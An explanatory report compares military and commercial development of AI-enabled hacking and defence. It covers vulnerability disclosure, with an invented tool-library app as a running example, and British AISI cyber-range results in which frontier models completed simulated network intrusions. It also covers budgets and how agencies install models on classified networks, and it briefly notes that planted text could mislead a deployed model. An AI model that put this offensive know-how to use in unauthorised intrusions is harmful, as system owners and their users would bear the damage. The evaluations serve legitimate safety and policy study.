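# Military and commercial development of AI-enabled cyber capabilities: who leads, and what secrecy does to public benefit

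## What AI-enabled cyber capability is and what it means to lead in it

AI-enabled cyber capability is the ability of an AI system to find, exploit or repair flaws in software, or to carry out or stop an intrusion into a computer system. People in software companies, universities, criminal groups and intelligence agencies have done this work by hand for decades. Since about 2024, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have done a growing share of it.

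*The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress, traces how AI's cyber capabilities have grown. In the summer of 2024, an agent built on a language model found and repaired a flaw in SQLite, a common database program, during a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. By late spring 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had used commercial models to find 15 previously unreported flaws, and that summer Google announced roughly 20 more found by its Big Sleep agent. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at hacking to release to the public. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the companies that build such models, and his argument that none of this should have surprised anyone suits its members, but the dates and counts still show a steady increase.

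Governments and companies both want the strongest AI-enabled cyber capabilities, and both keep parts of them secret. Whether one side is ahead, and whether its secrecy protects the public, depends on the definitions of a few terms that even specialists use loosely.

### A flaw from discovery to repair

ShedBook is an invented program that forty neighbourhood tool libraries use to let members reserve items such as drills and ladders. Each reservation has its own web page, whose address ends in the reservation number, such as 1041. The program checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the reservation belongs to them. Anyone with an account can therefore read or cancel a neighbour's booking by changing the last digit of the address.

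The missing check is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or its set-up that lets someone do what the owner did not allow. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that has helped people report flaws for more than thirty years, defines the term in much the same way. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* includes poor configuration, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes, alongside coding errors. As the engineering society IEEE points out, a flaw leads to harm only if someone is able to exploit it and has a path to reach it. A copy of ShedBook on a computer without an internet connection has the same missing check but is at much less risk from it.

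An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Here it could be a ten-line script that runs through the reservation numbers and cancels every ladder booking for Saturday morning.

The missing check in ShedBook is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, until Ben, who wrote the program, learns of it. The term has other meanings too. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three: a flaw that neither the maker nor the public knows about, a flaw that becomes public before the maker hears of it, and a flaw that becomes public before a fix exists. The US government uses the first of these when it decides, through its equities process, whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it for intelligence and military use. *Explaining Security Lingo*, from the software company Red Hat, uses the word for a flaw that someone publishes while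 no patch is available. Two people counting the zero-days in the same list can therefore get different totals if they use different definitions.

Ana, a member of one of the libraries, notices the missing check. She could cancel her neighbours' bookings or post the trick on a forum, but she writes to Ben instead. Telling the maker of the software about a vulnerability so that it can be repaired is called disclosure. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, divides coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) into phases. Ana has completed discovery and reporting. Ben now validates the report by repeating her steps until he sees a stranger's booking, and he ranks it above the misprinted calendar he had planned to fix that week. For remediation, he adds a line of code that checks that the visitor owns the booking, and tests it. The changed code is called a patch. He publishes it with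 a short notice, and the libraries install it.

Most of the libraries install the fix, but at three of them the volunteer who looks after the computer is on holiday. Those three are in more danger the day after Ben publishes his notice than the day before, because the notice tells every reader where the mistake is. A fourth library runs a version so old that Ben no longer supports it, so its flaw will probably stay open indefinitely. CERT/CC calls such a flaw a "forever day".

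### Where AI enters, and whom it helps

To discover flaws, a developer puts a model inside agent software, which gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The agent reads ShedBook's code and guesses that the reservation page lacks an ownership check. To test this, it starts a private copy of the program, logs in as one made-up member and requests another member's booking. If the booking appears, the guess was right; otherwise the agent goes on to the next guess. Guesses take little effort, so the agent produces a great many, and somebody has to sort them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the company's programme for open-source software, in which every distinct crash or suspected flaw counts only as a "candidate" until triage. Outside security firms do the triage before they notify the software's maintainers.

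Exploiting flaws is a separate skill from finding them, and a model that can only find them leaves the hard part to a human expert. Most serious attacks use several flaws in a row, each of which gives the attacker one small power, such as reading memory that should be out of reach. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that their main worry about Mythos Preview was its ability to both turn raw flaws into such powers and combine those powers into a complete attack.

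For repair, Meserole lists ranking the findings, writing and testing patches, and speeding up their installation. Agents can also read network alerts and write rules that detect a new method of attack. So far AI seems to have helped discovery more than repair. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, about one in eight. The true share is probably higher, because maintainers can patch without telling Anthropic, and they had had little time to act on the newest reports.

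Attackers and defenders both need to know where the mistake is and what input triggers it. Ana's letter to Ben would be just as useful to a vandal, but she can't leave out the details because Ben has to reproduce the fault before he can fix it. Once a patch is released, a vandal can still succeed if even one of the forty libraries hasn't installed it. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, organisations have for years taken weeks to months to install a patch after its release, whereas AI could cut the time from discovery to exploitation to minutes or hours. In the past, attackers exploited only 5 to 6 per cent of discovered vulnerabilities. Writing an exploit took scarce expert time, which protected organisations that were slow to patch, but a capable model could remove that protection.

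### Who develops it

Commercial laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and sell access to them. These models learn hacking as one skill among many. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that was also "strikingly capable" at computer security.

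Military cyber commands defend the armed forces' networks and attack those of opponents. The American one is US Cyber Command, which includes the Cyber National Mission Force. Signals-intelligence agencies collect foreign communications, now often by breaking into the computers that carry them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ are the best-known examples. Defence contractors build tools for both and lend them staff, often under classified contracts, so there is little public record of their work.

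The last group is publicly funded researchers, including university teams like the one at Berkeley and state bodies that evaluate systems built by others. Britain's AI Security Institute has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reproduces the institute's account. Its tests began with questions put to a chatbot and have progressed to simulated multi-step attacks.

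### The double mission of a signals-intelligence agency

The NSA breaks into other people's systems and protects its own government's. An archived NSA statement traces this arrangement to a 1981 executive order and names "two national missions", gathering foreign signals intelligence and securing the information systems that matter to US national security. The current description in NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* includes both and adds that the agency enables "computer network operations", the official term for actions inside computer networks, including attacks. The systems it protects hold classified data, command forces or run weapons, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Britain has a similar arrangement. Its National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the public on defence, is part of GCHQ.

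The usual argument for keeping the two missions together is that they require the same skills. But the missions conflict when a flaw is in software that everybody uses. Suppose a foreign defence ministry and a US army base both book their lorries through ShedBook. The NSA's collectors would want to keep the missing check secret from Ben so that they could use it to spy on the ministry, while its defenders would want to tell him today so that he could fix it and protect the base.

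Both missions were evident in December 2026. The NSA told the operators of national security systems to move quickly to newer encryption, which scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. One reason it gave was that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* attributes the same practice to intelligence agencies "in the U.S. and elsewhere".

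AI models have entered both defensive and offensive cyber work. On the defensive side, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reported that a US official said in June 2026 that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during an authorised test. The same month, Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a Financial Times story that the NSA was using the model for attacks, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. The second claim deserves less weight because it rests on press reporting rather than an official statement.

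### Four questions inside "who leads"

A statement that a company or a country "leads" in AI-enabled cyber capability can answer any of four questions:

1. Who has the strongest general model?
2. Who has the best agent software and data around it?
3. Who can use it in real operations?
4. Who gets access first?

A general model's strength depends on how its developer trained it, and outsiders can test the model if the developer lets them. With good agent software and data, a team can do well using a model it did not build. The Berkeley researchers, for example, found their 15 flaws in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Real operations also require things that no laboratory can train into a model, above all legal authority to enter someone else's system, but also knowledge of the target and people who will answer for the result. Whoever controls a model decides who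 gets access to it first.

Mythos Preview shows how much the answers can differ. Anthropic built the model. If the Financial Times story is right, the NSA used it against foreign targets, which Anthropic has no authority to do itself. About 50 organisations got first access through Project Glasswing, a limited release that began in April 2026 with partners such as Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, was still a candidate for access in June and received it later, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. Even then it ran only small experiments, because officials did not want to send sensitive government data to a foreign company's servers. The public record does not show who had the best agent software and data, because intelligence agencies do not publish what they build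 around a model.

Much of the disagreement over whether the military or industry is ahead arises because people are answering different questions on this list. Someone who puts the military ahead because of the NSA's operations and someone who puts industry ahead because of Anthropic's test scores can both be right.

### Three kinds of secrecy

State classification is secrecy imposed by law. Officials decide what to classify, and an insider who reveals classified information may go to prison. Classification can cover a programme's existence or basic facts about an agency. TechTarget's *What is the NSA and how does it work* notes that the NSA's budget and number of employees are both classified. Classification can last for decades, and the people a secret affects have no say in when it ends.

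Commercial confidentiality rests on contracts and a company's control of its own property. A laboratory may withhold a model, its training methods or its test results, and may require its customers to keep information confidential. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that Glasswing partners had asked for confidentiality agreements at the start, and that Anthropic later adapted the agreements so that partners could share key information more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for such a change because the programme left most of them out. The parties to a contract can loosen it quickly if they want to, but that depends on their own interests, which may or may not match the public's.

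Specialists call the short silence before a patch, like the one Ana and Ben kept, an embargo. It covers one flaw and gives the maker a limited time to fix it, typically 90 days before the finder publishes, according to Tech Brew. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises maintainers to prepare a private place to write patches and a list of people to warn early. AI companies have adopted this practice for flaws their own systems find, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) explicitly includes discoveries by AI agents. CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely with each added party and week, and that if one person can find a flaw, somebody else can too. Evidence that attackers already use the flaw is a strong reason to publish sooner.

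The forty tool libraries hear nothing in all three cases, so they can't tell them apart. Real cases can be just as hard to distinguish. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic ended an ordinary embargo by publishing a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two new encryption standards, which it had already shown to outside cryptographers and the US government. Two days later, US agencies announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They gave no details beyond an assurance that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the warning referred to Anthropic's result. The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption.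 Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had received a briefing and added, in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, "No, we can't give you all the details yet." The "yet" suggests an embargo, but the official statements don't rule out that part of the matter is classified, in which case there may be no planned publication date.

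## Why the strongest general models are built by companies

The strongest publicly known general AI models come from companies. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two models, both built by OpenAI, had passed its hardest hacking test so far. Companies lead mainly because training such a model takes a lot of resources, and they can spread the cost across many customers.

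### What it takes to train a frontier model

Developers train a language model by having it predict text and code, adjusting billions of internal numbers after each error. Later they set it practice tasks and reward good attempts. Training takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Running the finished model also takes computing power, and long cyber tasks use a lot of it. Developers measure that use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the American policy research group IAPS, cites AISI tests in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent. More computing power therefore helps an organisation both to train a better model and to get better results from the one it has.

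Developers have to pay for chips and buildings long before a model earns any money. Investors accept the wait because the finished model can serve accountants, programmers and call centres as well as security teams. A military command has only its own needs to justify the expense, and its funding comes through a yearly budget. The US defence law for fiscal 2023 required Cyber Command to write a five-year plan for AI. The command set up a task force in 2024 and first requested dedicated AI funding for fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations*.

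Few people know how to train a frontier model. Companies can offer them shares, hire them from almost any country and let them start without a security clearance. The Pentagon is also short of skilled people, but mostly of a different kind. Someone who can defend a power station's network doesn't necessarily know how to train a large model. MeriTalk reported that Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told Congress that talent would be the "linchpin" of its plans, which aim to give Cyber Command deeper expertise in areas such as cloud security, industrial control systems and AI.

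Much of the training data is public text and code that any well-funded organisation can collect. Companies also buy data and add practice tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming exercises with automated tests. Governments hold data that companies lack, including records of real intrusions, but those records need work before anyone can train on them. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, Cyber Command still planned to develop standards for sorting and labelling its operational data, according to Perez.

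The last input is feedback from paying users. Programmers use commercial models for real work, and a developer can learn which tasks its model fails, as far as its contracts let it see that work. The users' fees also help pay for the next model. A classified tool has far fewer users, and the records of their work usually have to stay inside a secure network.

A state would probably find a company's users the hardest input to copy. It can buy chips, raise salaries and collect public code, but it can't easily find millions of people who will pay to use its model for ordinary work. This argument is based on how states and companies work, and nobody has measured how much each input contributes.

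### How hacking skill comes with programming skill

Suppose Ben asks a model why ShedBook's members sometimes see the wrong booking. The model has to guess at the cause and test its guess, just as an agent does when it looks for a way into a system. A company that trains its model to help Ben therefore also trains it to help attackers, unless the company adds safeguards that make the model refuse them.

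To carry out a full attack, a model also has to remember which machines it has reached and which ideas have failed, often for hours. IAPS describes how earlier models lost track as an operation grew longer and repeated failed approaches. Companies have a commercial reason to fix that weakness because customers want agents that can finish long programming jobs without help.

Scores on programming and hacking tests have risen together. Meserole, whose organisation represents the large developers, cites an early 2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects. The forecasters expected the best score to rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent by early 2026. The leading models of early 2026 reached about 80 per cent, and Mythos Preview later reached 93. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a common hacking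 benchmark. The programming scores call for some caution, because an OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems.

AISI's own figures give better support. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software engineering tasks, it estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using data from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests. Some agreement is to be expected because both kinds of test involve a lot of code, but the two rates would probably differ more if hacking skill depended on something specific to hacking.

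A company can still add security exercises to its model's training, and a weapons programme could do the same. But the company would already have most of the ability as a by-product of building a model it can sell to everyone.

### The Pentagon's budget and the companies' spending

Cyber Command requested $5 million for its AI programme in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, and $138 million for fiscal 2027. The Pentagon plans to spend about $20.5 billion on all its cyberspace activities in fiscal 2027, up 36 per cent from about $15.1 billion, according to MeriTalk. It has also requested $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* interprets this as data centres and chips that the government owns outright, but the budget document doesn't break down the sum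 or name the agency that would spend it.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. The last column of the table divides that total by each of the Pentagon's figures.

| Pentagon item | Amount | Status | Companies' $725 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
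| Cyber Command's AI programme, fiscal 2026 | $5 million | Requested | 145,000 |
| Cyber Command's AI programme, fiscal 2027 | $138 million | Requested | about 5,250 |
| All cyberspace activities, fiscal 2026 | about $15.1 billion | In the fiscal 2026 defence budget | about 48 |
| All cyberspace activities, fiscal 2027 | about $20.5 billion | Requested | about 35 |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure, fiscal 2027 | $4.2 billion | Requested, needs a separate law | about 173 |

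At the planned rate, the four companies would spend Cyber Command's $138 million in about 100 minutes and the $4.2 billion in about two days.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in what each side spends on AI for cyber work. The companies' money also pays for the computers behind web searches, videos and rented storage, and in Amazon's case for warehouses. Only part of it goes to training models, and little of that is specifically for hacking. The four companies don't include OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing power from some of them. The Pentagon's $20.5 billion also covers other things, with $12.1 billion for protecting weapons, networks and other systems, $7.7 billion for operations, and $633 million for research and development. The NSA's full budget is classified, so its spending on AI can't be worked out from public figures.

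Even if only 1 percent of the companies' $725 billion went into training frontier models, that would still be $7.25 billion, about 11 times the Pentagon's whole request for cyber research and development.

Most of the Pentagon figures are requests, which Congress can cut or refuse. MeriTalk writes that the fiscal 2026 budget "included" the $15.1 billion, but Congress may not have enacted exactly that sum. The $4.2 billion is the least certain because all of it depends on a reconciliation bill, a special budget law outside the normal yearly process, and the programme received nothing in fiscal 2026. The companies' $725 billion is also only a plan, but their managers can change it without asking a legislature.

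Cyber Command's AI request also suggests that the command expects to use models built by others. Perez reports that the first $5 million was for testing commercial AI in 90-day cycles. The $138 million would give staff access to language models at several levels of classification and set up AI task forces across the command. The budget documents list "model training" as only one of many items. Cyber Command expects its AI spending to fall to $124 million in fiscal 2028, then to $50 million and $47 million in the next two years. Frontier developers have had to spend more on each generation of models, so a falling budget fits a plan to install AI tools better than a plan to compete with those developers.

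### What the British tests have found

AISI tests models before and after their release and publishes many of the results. Its larger tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. In one range, The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a network that controls industrial equipment. Zero Energy, the newest and hardest range, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research.

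| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None, with an average of 16 steps out of 32 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10, with an average of 22 steps |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
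| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The April figures come from AISI's account of its Mythos Preview tests. Each version had only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the rise from three solutions to six could easily be chance. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had solved that range before.

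AISI also uses shorter tasks to estimate how fast models are improving. It works out how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then outperformed both trends.

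These estimates are rough at the top end. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set is now too easy to measure the best models. AISI timed people on just over a third of all its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps the scores comparable but makes every model look weaker than it is. The trend doesn't depend on any single model, though, since leaving one out only moves the 4.7-month figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

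Unlike The Last Ones, the Zero Energy range has no route through it planned by its designers. AISI spent five months on the range with help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate account systems for its corporate, management and research sections, and software on its machines that blocks suspicious activity. The models began on a computer with network access but no login details. They had to obtain the password hash for the main administrator account in the research section. A password hash is a scrambled form of the password that can sometimes be used in its place.

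AISI gave the models that goal and no hints. They formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

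Real software is still a harder target. The security company Irregular tests models on real programs and devices with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, and it found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, some in widely used software. But Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any in the top category.

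So far AISI has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, and it plans to test other companies' models next. Its published results can show how fast commercial models are improving, but not how they compare with a classified government system.

### What a range without defenders leaves out

A good security team watches for alerts. If it sees an intruder, it can disconnect the computer, reset the stolen password and look for other signs of the same attack. The intruder may lose hours of work, so they have to move quietly. The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no human or AI responded to attacks. A model could run experiments for 15 hours, though a real security team might have noticed the first few.

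There is little evidence on how much difference an active defender makes. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 per cent when an automated defender closed connections and changed the network's rules during the attack. Alias Robotics sells security products, so independent tests would be more convincing. The wide range also suggests that the result depends heavily on the network.

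Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended in other ways. A set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, as if they had already broken in, but they still had no login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will correct this in the next version and test attacks from outside and inside separately. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that helps protect password hashes, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network had no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies now rely on.

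AISI nevertheless calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It reasons that better agent software, a larger budget or a human helper could improve the models' performance. That is a fair claim about the models, but faults in the network still made it easier to attack. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so the results don't show what the public could do with either model.

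In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC writes that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Attacks on weaker networks already happen. IAPS describes a case in early 2026 in which one person reportedly used AI to help attack nine Mexican government organisations and got into hundreds of servers in under two months. That case shows what AI can add to a human attacker's work, while AISI uses its ranges to test what a model can do alone.

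### Whether smaller models can do the same work for less

If small or open-weight models could find the same flaws at lower cost with good agent software, the companies' lead in general models would matter much less. Some evidence suggests they can. IAPS states that weaker models in purpose-built systems have outperformed stronger ones at finding flaws and writing exploits, and that smaller models, some dating from late 2024, have completed some cyber ranges with the right tools. Models much weaker than today's were also enough for an agent to find and repair a flaw in SQLite in 2024, and for the Berkeley team to find 15 flaws in 2025.

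Booz Allen, a large US defence contractor, makes a similar argument in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). It tested American and Chinese models on the stages of a network attack and concluded that the risk increasingly depends on the whole system: the model plus its agent software, its tools and its freedom to act. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the contractor's ranking of models no longer held once such software was added. Booz Allen has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells cyber services to the government. Its original index also left out GPT-6 Astra, the model most likely to have stood apart from the rest.

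The result of any such comparison depends on how much help the models get. It is much easier for a model to find the flaw in ShedBook when shown the faulty page than when given the whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, the small blocks that make up its code, and one of them has a dangerous flaw. A small model might recognise that flaw nine times out of ten when shown the right function, and so look as good as a large one. But if it also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the sound functions, searching the whole program will produce about 500 false alarms and at most one real discovery.

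Good agent software can remove many of those false alarms by running the program and checking whether the supposed flaw causes a crash. This works less well for a mistake like ShedBook's, where nothing crashes and the agent has to recognize that members shouldn't be able to cancel each other's bookings.

IAPS doesn't explain in its main text whether the weaker models it mentions were told where to look. Some tests deliberately give the model the flaw. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, partly with a benchmark called ExploitBench. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the benchmark measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit "given a vulnerability". A good score is useful information, but it doesn't show that the model could have found the flaw itself.

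Zero Energy and Irregular's tests give no such help, and the newer model did clearly better in both. Although GPT-5.6 Sol was a recent frontier model, it never solved Zero Energy, while the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. AISI didn't try small models with specialised agent software on the range, so the result can't settle the dispute, but it does suggest that the model matters a great deal when the task is long and the steps aren't given in advance.

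The price per token is also a poor guide to cost. The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. If an attempt costs $10 and works once in a hundred times, each success costs $1,000 on average, excluding the cost of checking the failures. IAPS puts Mythos Preview's running costs at about five times those of Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview could still be cheaper per success if its attempts worked more than five times as often. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for less than half of what GPT-6 Astra needed, and Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost much less than Sol's at the same price per token.

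For a narrow job, such as checking one kind of program for one kind of mistake, a cheap model with good agent software may well be the better choice. Large models have the clearest advantage in long, open-ended attacks, but even that may not last. AISI thinks open-weight models could reach a similar level in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

IAPS suggests that a government with plenty of computing power could also train and run specialised systems to search a particular target's software for flaws when it needed them, instead of relying on a stockpile. It wouldn't need the world's best general model for this, although its agent software would probably find more flaws with a better model.

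## What military and intelligence agencies add to commercial models

Military and intelligence agencies combine commercial models with things no company can buy, such as legal authority and access to foreign systems. A company has no right to use its model against a foreign ministry's computers, however strong the model is, but the NSA or Cyber Command can have that right. Nothing public suggests that either agency has built a general model as strong as the best commercial ones, so agencies bring company models into their own networks.

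### How a commercial model gets onto a classified network

Suppose the army base that books its lorries through ShedBook keeps its copy on a classified network, because the bookings reveal where its units are going. A military team wants to use a commercial model to check that copy for flaws. Procedures differ between agencies, so this is a simplified account of what the team has to do.

An agency begins by choosing a model. Public test scores help, but the developer's contract must also allow the work, and a dispute over terms can rule out a model however well it scores. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to drop Anthropic unless the company lifted its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk". By May the Pentagon had signed large AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and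 Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*.

The model then needs security approval. Most customers use a commercial model by sending text over the internet to the developer's computers. The base can't do that with classified bookings, so the model has to run on computers that the government has approved for classified information. Security officials will want to know who can change the model, where it stores its records, and whether text planted in a document could mislead it. The developer also worries about theft, because anyone who steals a copy of the model's parameters can run it without permission or payment. The NSA has an AI Security Center for this kind of evaluation. *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, an official Defense Department article by Clark, reports that the agency's director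 thought the centre was already producing benefits, though a director can be expected to praise a new part of his own agency.

Installing even familiar software can fail. On 17 November 2026, NSANet, the internal network on which NSA staff share classified information, went down. Tucker and Toropin (2026) report in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* that the agency called this a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance and said its critical work continued. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the agency had tried to install a patch for serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, and some systems didn't restart. So many organisations were patching at once because AI tools had helped researchers exploit those flaws. The Indian Express, relaying CNN's reporting in *US security communications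 network goes down, 'code orange' issued*, adds that the NSA told most of its staff to stay away. A model with its own chips and agent software is a much larger change than an ordinary patch, and on a network without an internet connection somebody also has to bring in and check every later update.

The installed model has been trained on a lot of material about software but none about the base. The team can train it further on secret records, or leave it unchanged and have it look up records as it works. Further training may make it better at handling unusual systems, but it might then reveal secret information to a user who lacks the clearance for it. If the model looks up records instead, the network can apply its normal access rules.

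Even so, a model can combine permitted facts into a conclusion more secret than any of them. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, describes a hypothetical AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supplies, equipment readiness and deployments. It could work out which units will be in trouble over the next 60 days, even though no document contains that information. Similarly, lorry bookings and fuel orders at a base might together reveal a departure date.

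Before relying on the model, the team tests it on a copy of the network to see whether it finds known flaws and stays where it should. Army Cyber Command, the army's part of the wider command, is introducing AI agents gradually, a process its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, described in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Since April his staff have built agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, then planned a full defensive team of agents. People check the agents' work daily, retrain them where necessary and decide which tasks an agent might later do alone. In October 2026 Eubank said that all the work still had a human in the loop.

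The last requirement is legal authority. The commander responsible for the base's network can let the team search it. To enter the foreign ministry's copy of ShedBook, the same team would need authority to collect intelligence or carry out a military operation, and somebody would have to approve the target and the likely effects. At the NSA, people make the final decision on whether an AI system complies with the law, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*.

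Commercial models keep improving while an agency approves, installs and tests one. If that process took a hypothetical six months, then at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the newest commercial model could handle hacking tasks more than twice as long as the one just approved. An agency can shorten the wait by approving the surrounding system once and then changing the model inside it, though it would still have to test each new model.

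### What agencies have that companies lack

A company may attack its own systems and those of customers who agree, but breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries. Agencies such as the NSA and Cyber Command can get legal power to intrude abroad. The same general leads both, which gives him a role in U.S. offensive and defensive cyber operations, as Newsday (2026) reported before Gen. Joshua Rudd took the job.

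Agencies may also already have access to the networks they target. The NSA collects communications through wiretaps, undersea cables and corporate partnerships, according to TechSpot, and it may have had access to some foreign networks for years. A model that starts with such access can skip breaking in, the stage at which many attacks fail. The access is easily lost, because the network's owner may replace a machine or change a setting without knowing that an agency depends on it.

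Agencies can also add intelligence on the target. Anyone can read the code of an open-source program, but a spy agency may know which version a ministry runs, who maintains it and which of the ministry's computers matter. This narrows the search. As with the program of 10,000 functions, an agency that knows where to look could get good results from a model well below the frontier.

Agencies often struggle with too much information. In September 2026 the NSA's cybersecurity chief said that AI would let analysts finish tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Faster analysis can help an agency pick its targets sooner and so begin more operations.

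Some agencies keep exploits for flaws they haven't disclosed. An operator can use one of these exploits when a commercial model finds no way into a system. An agency could also test a new commercial model on software that has one of these flaws. If the model finds the flaw, other people with the same model can probably find it too.

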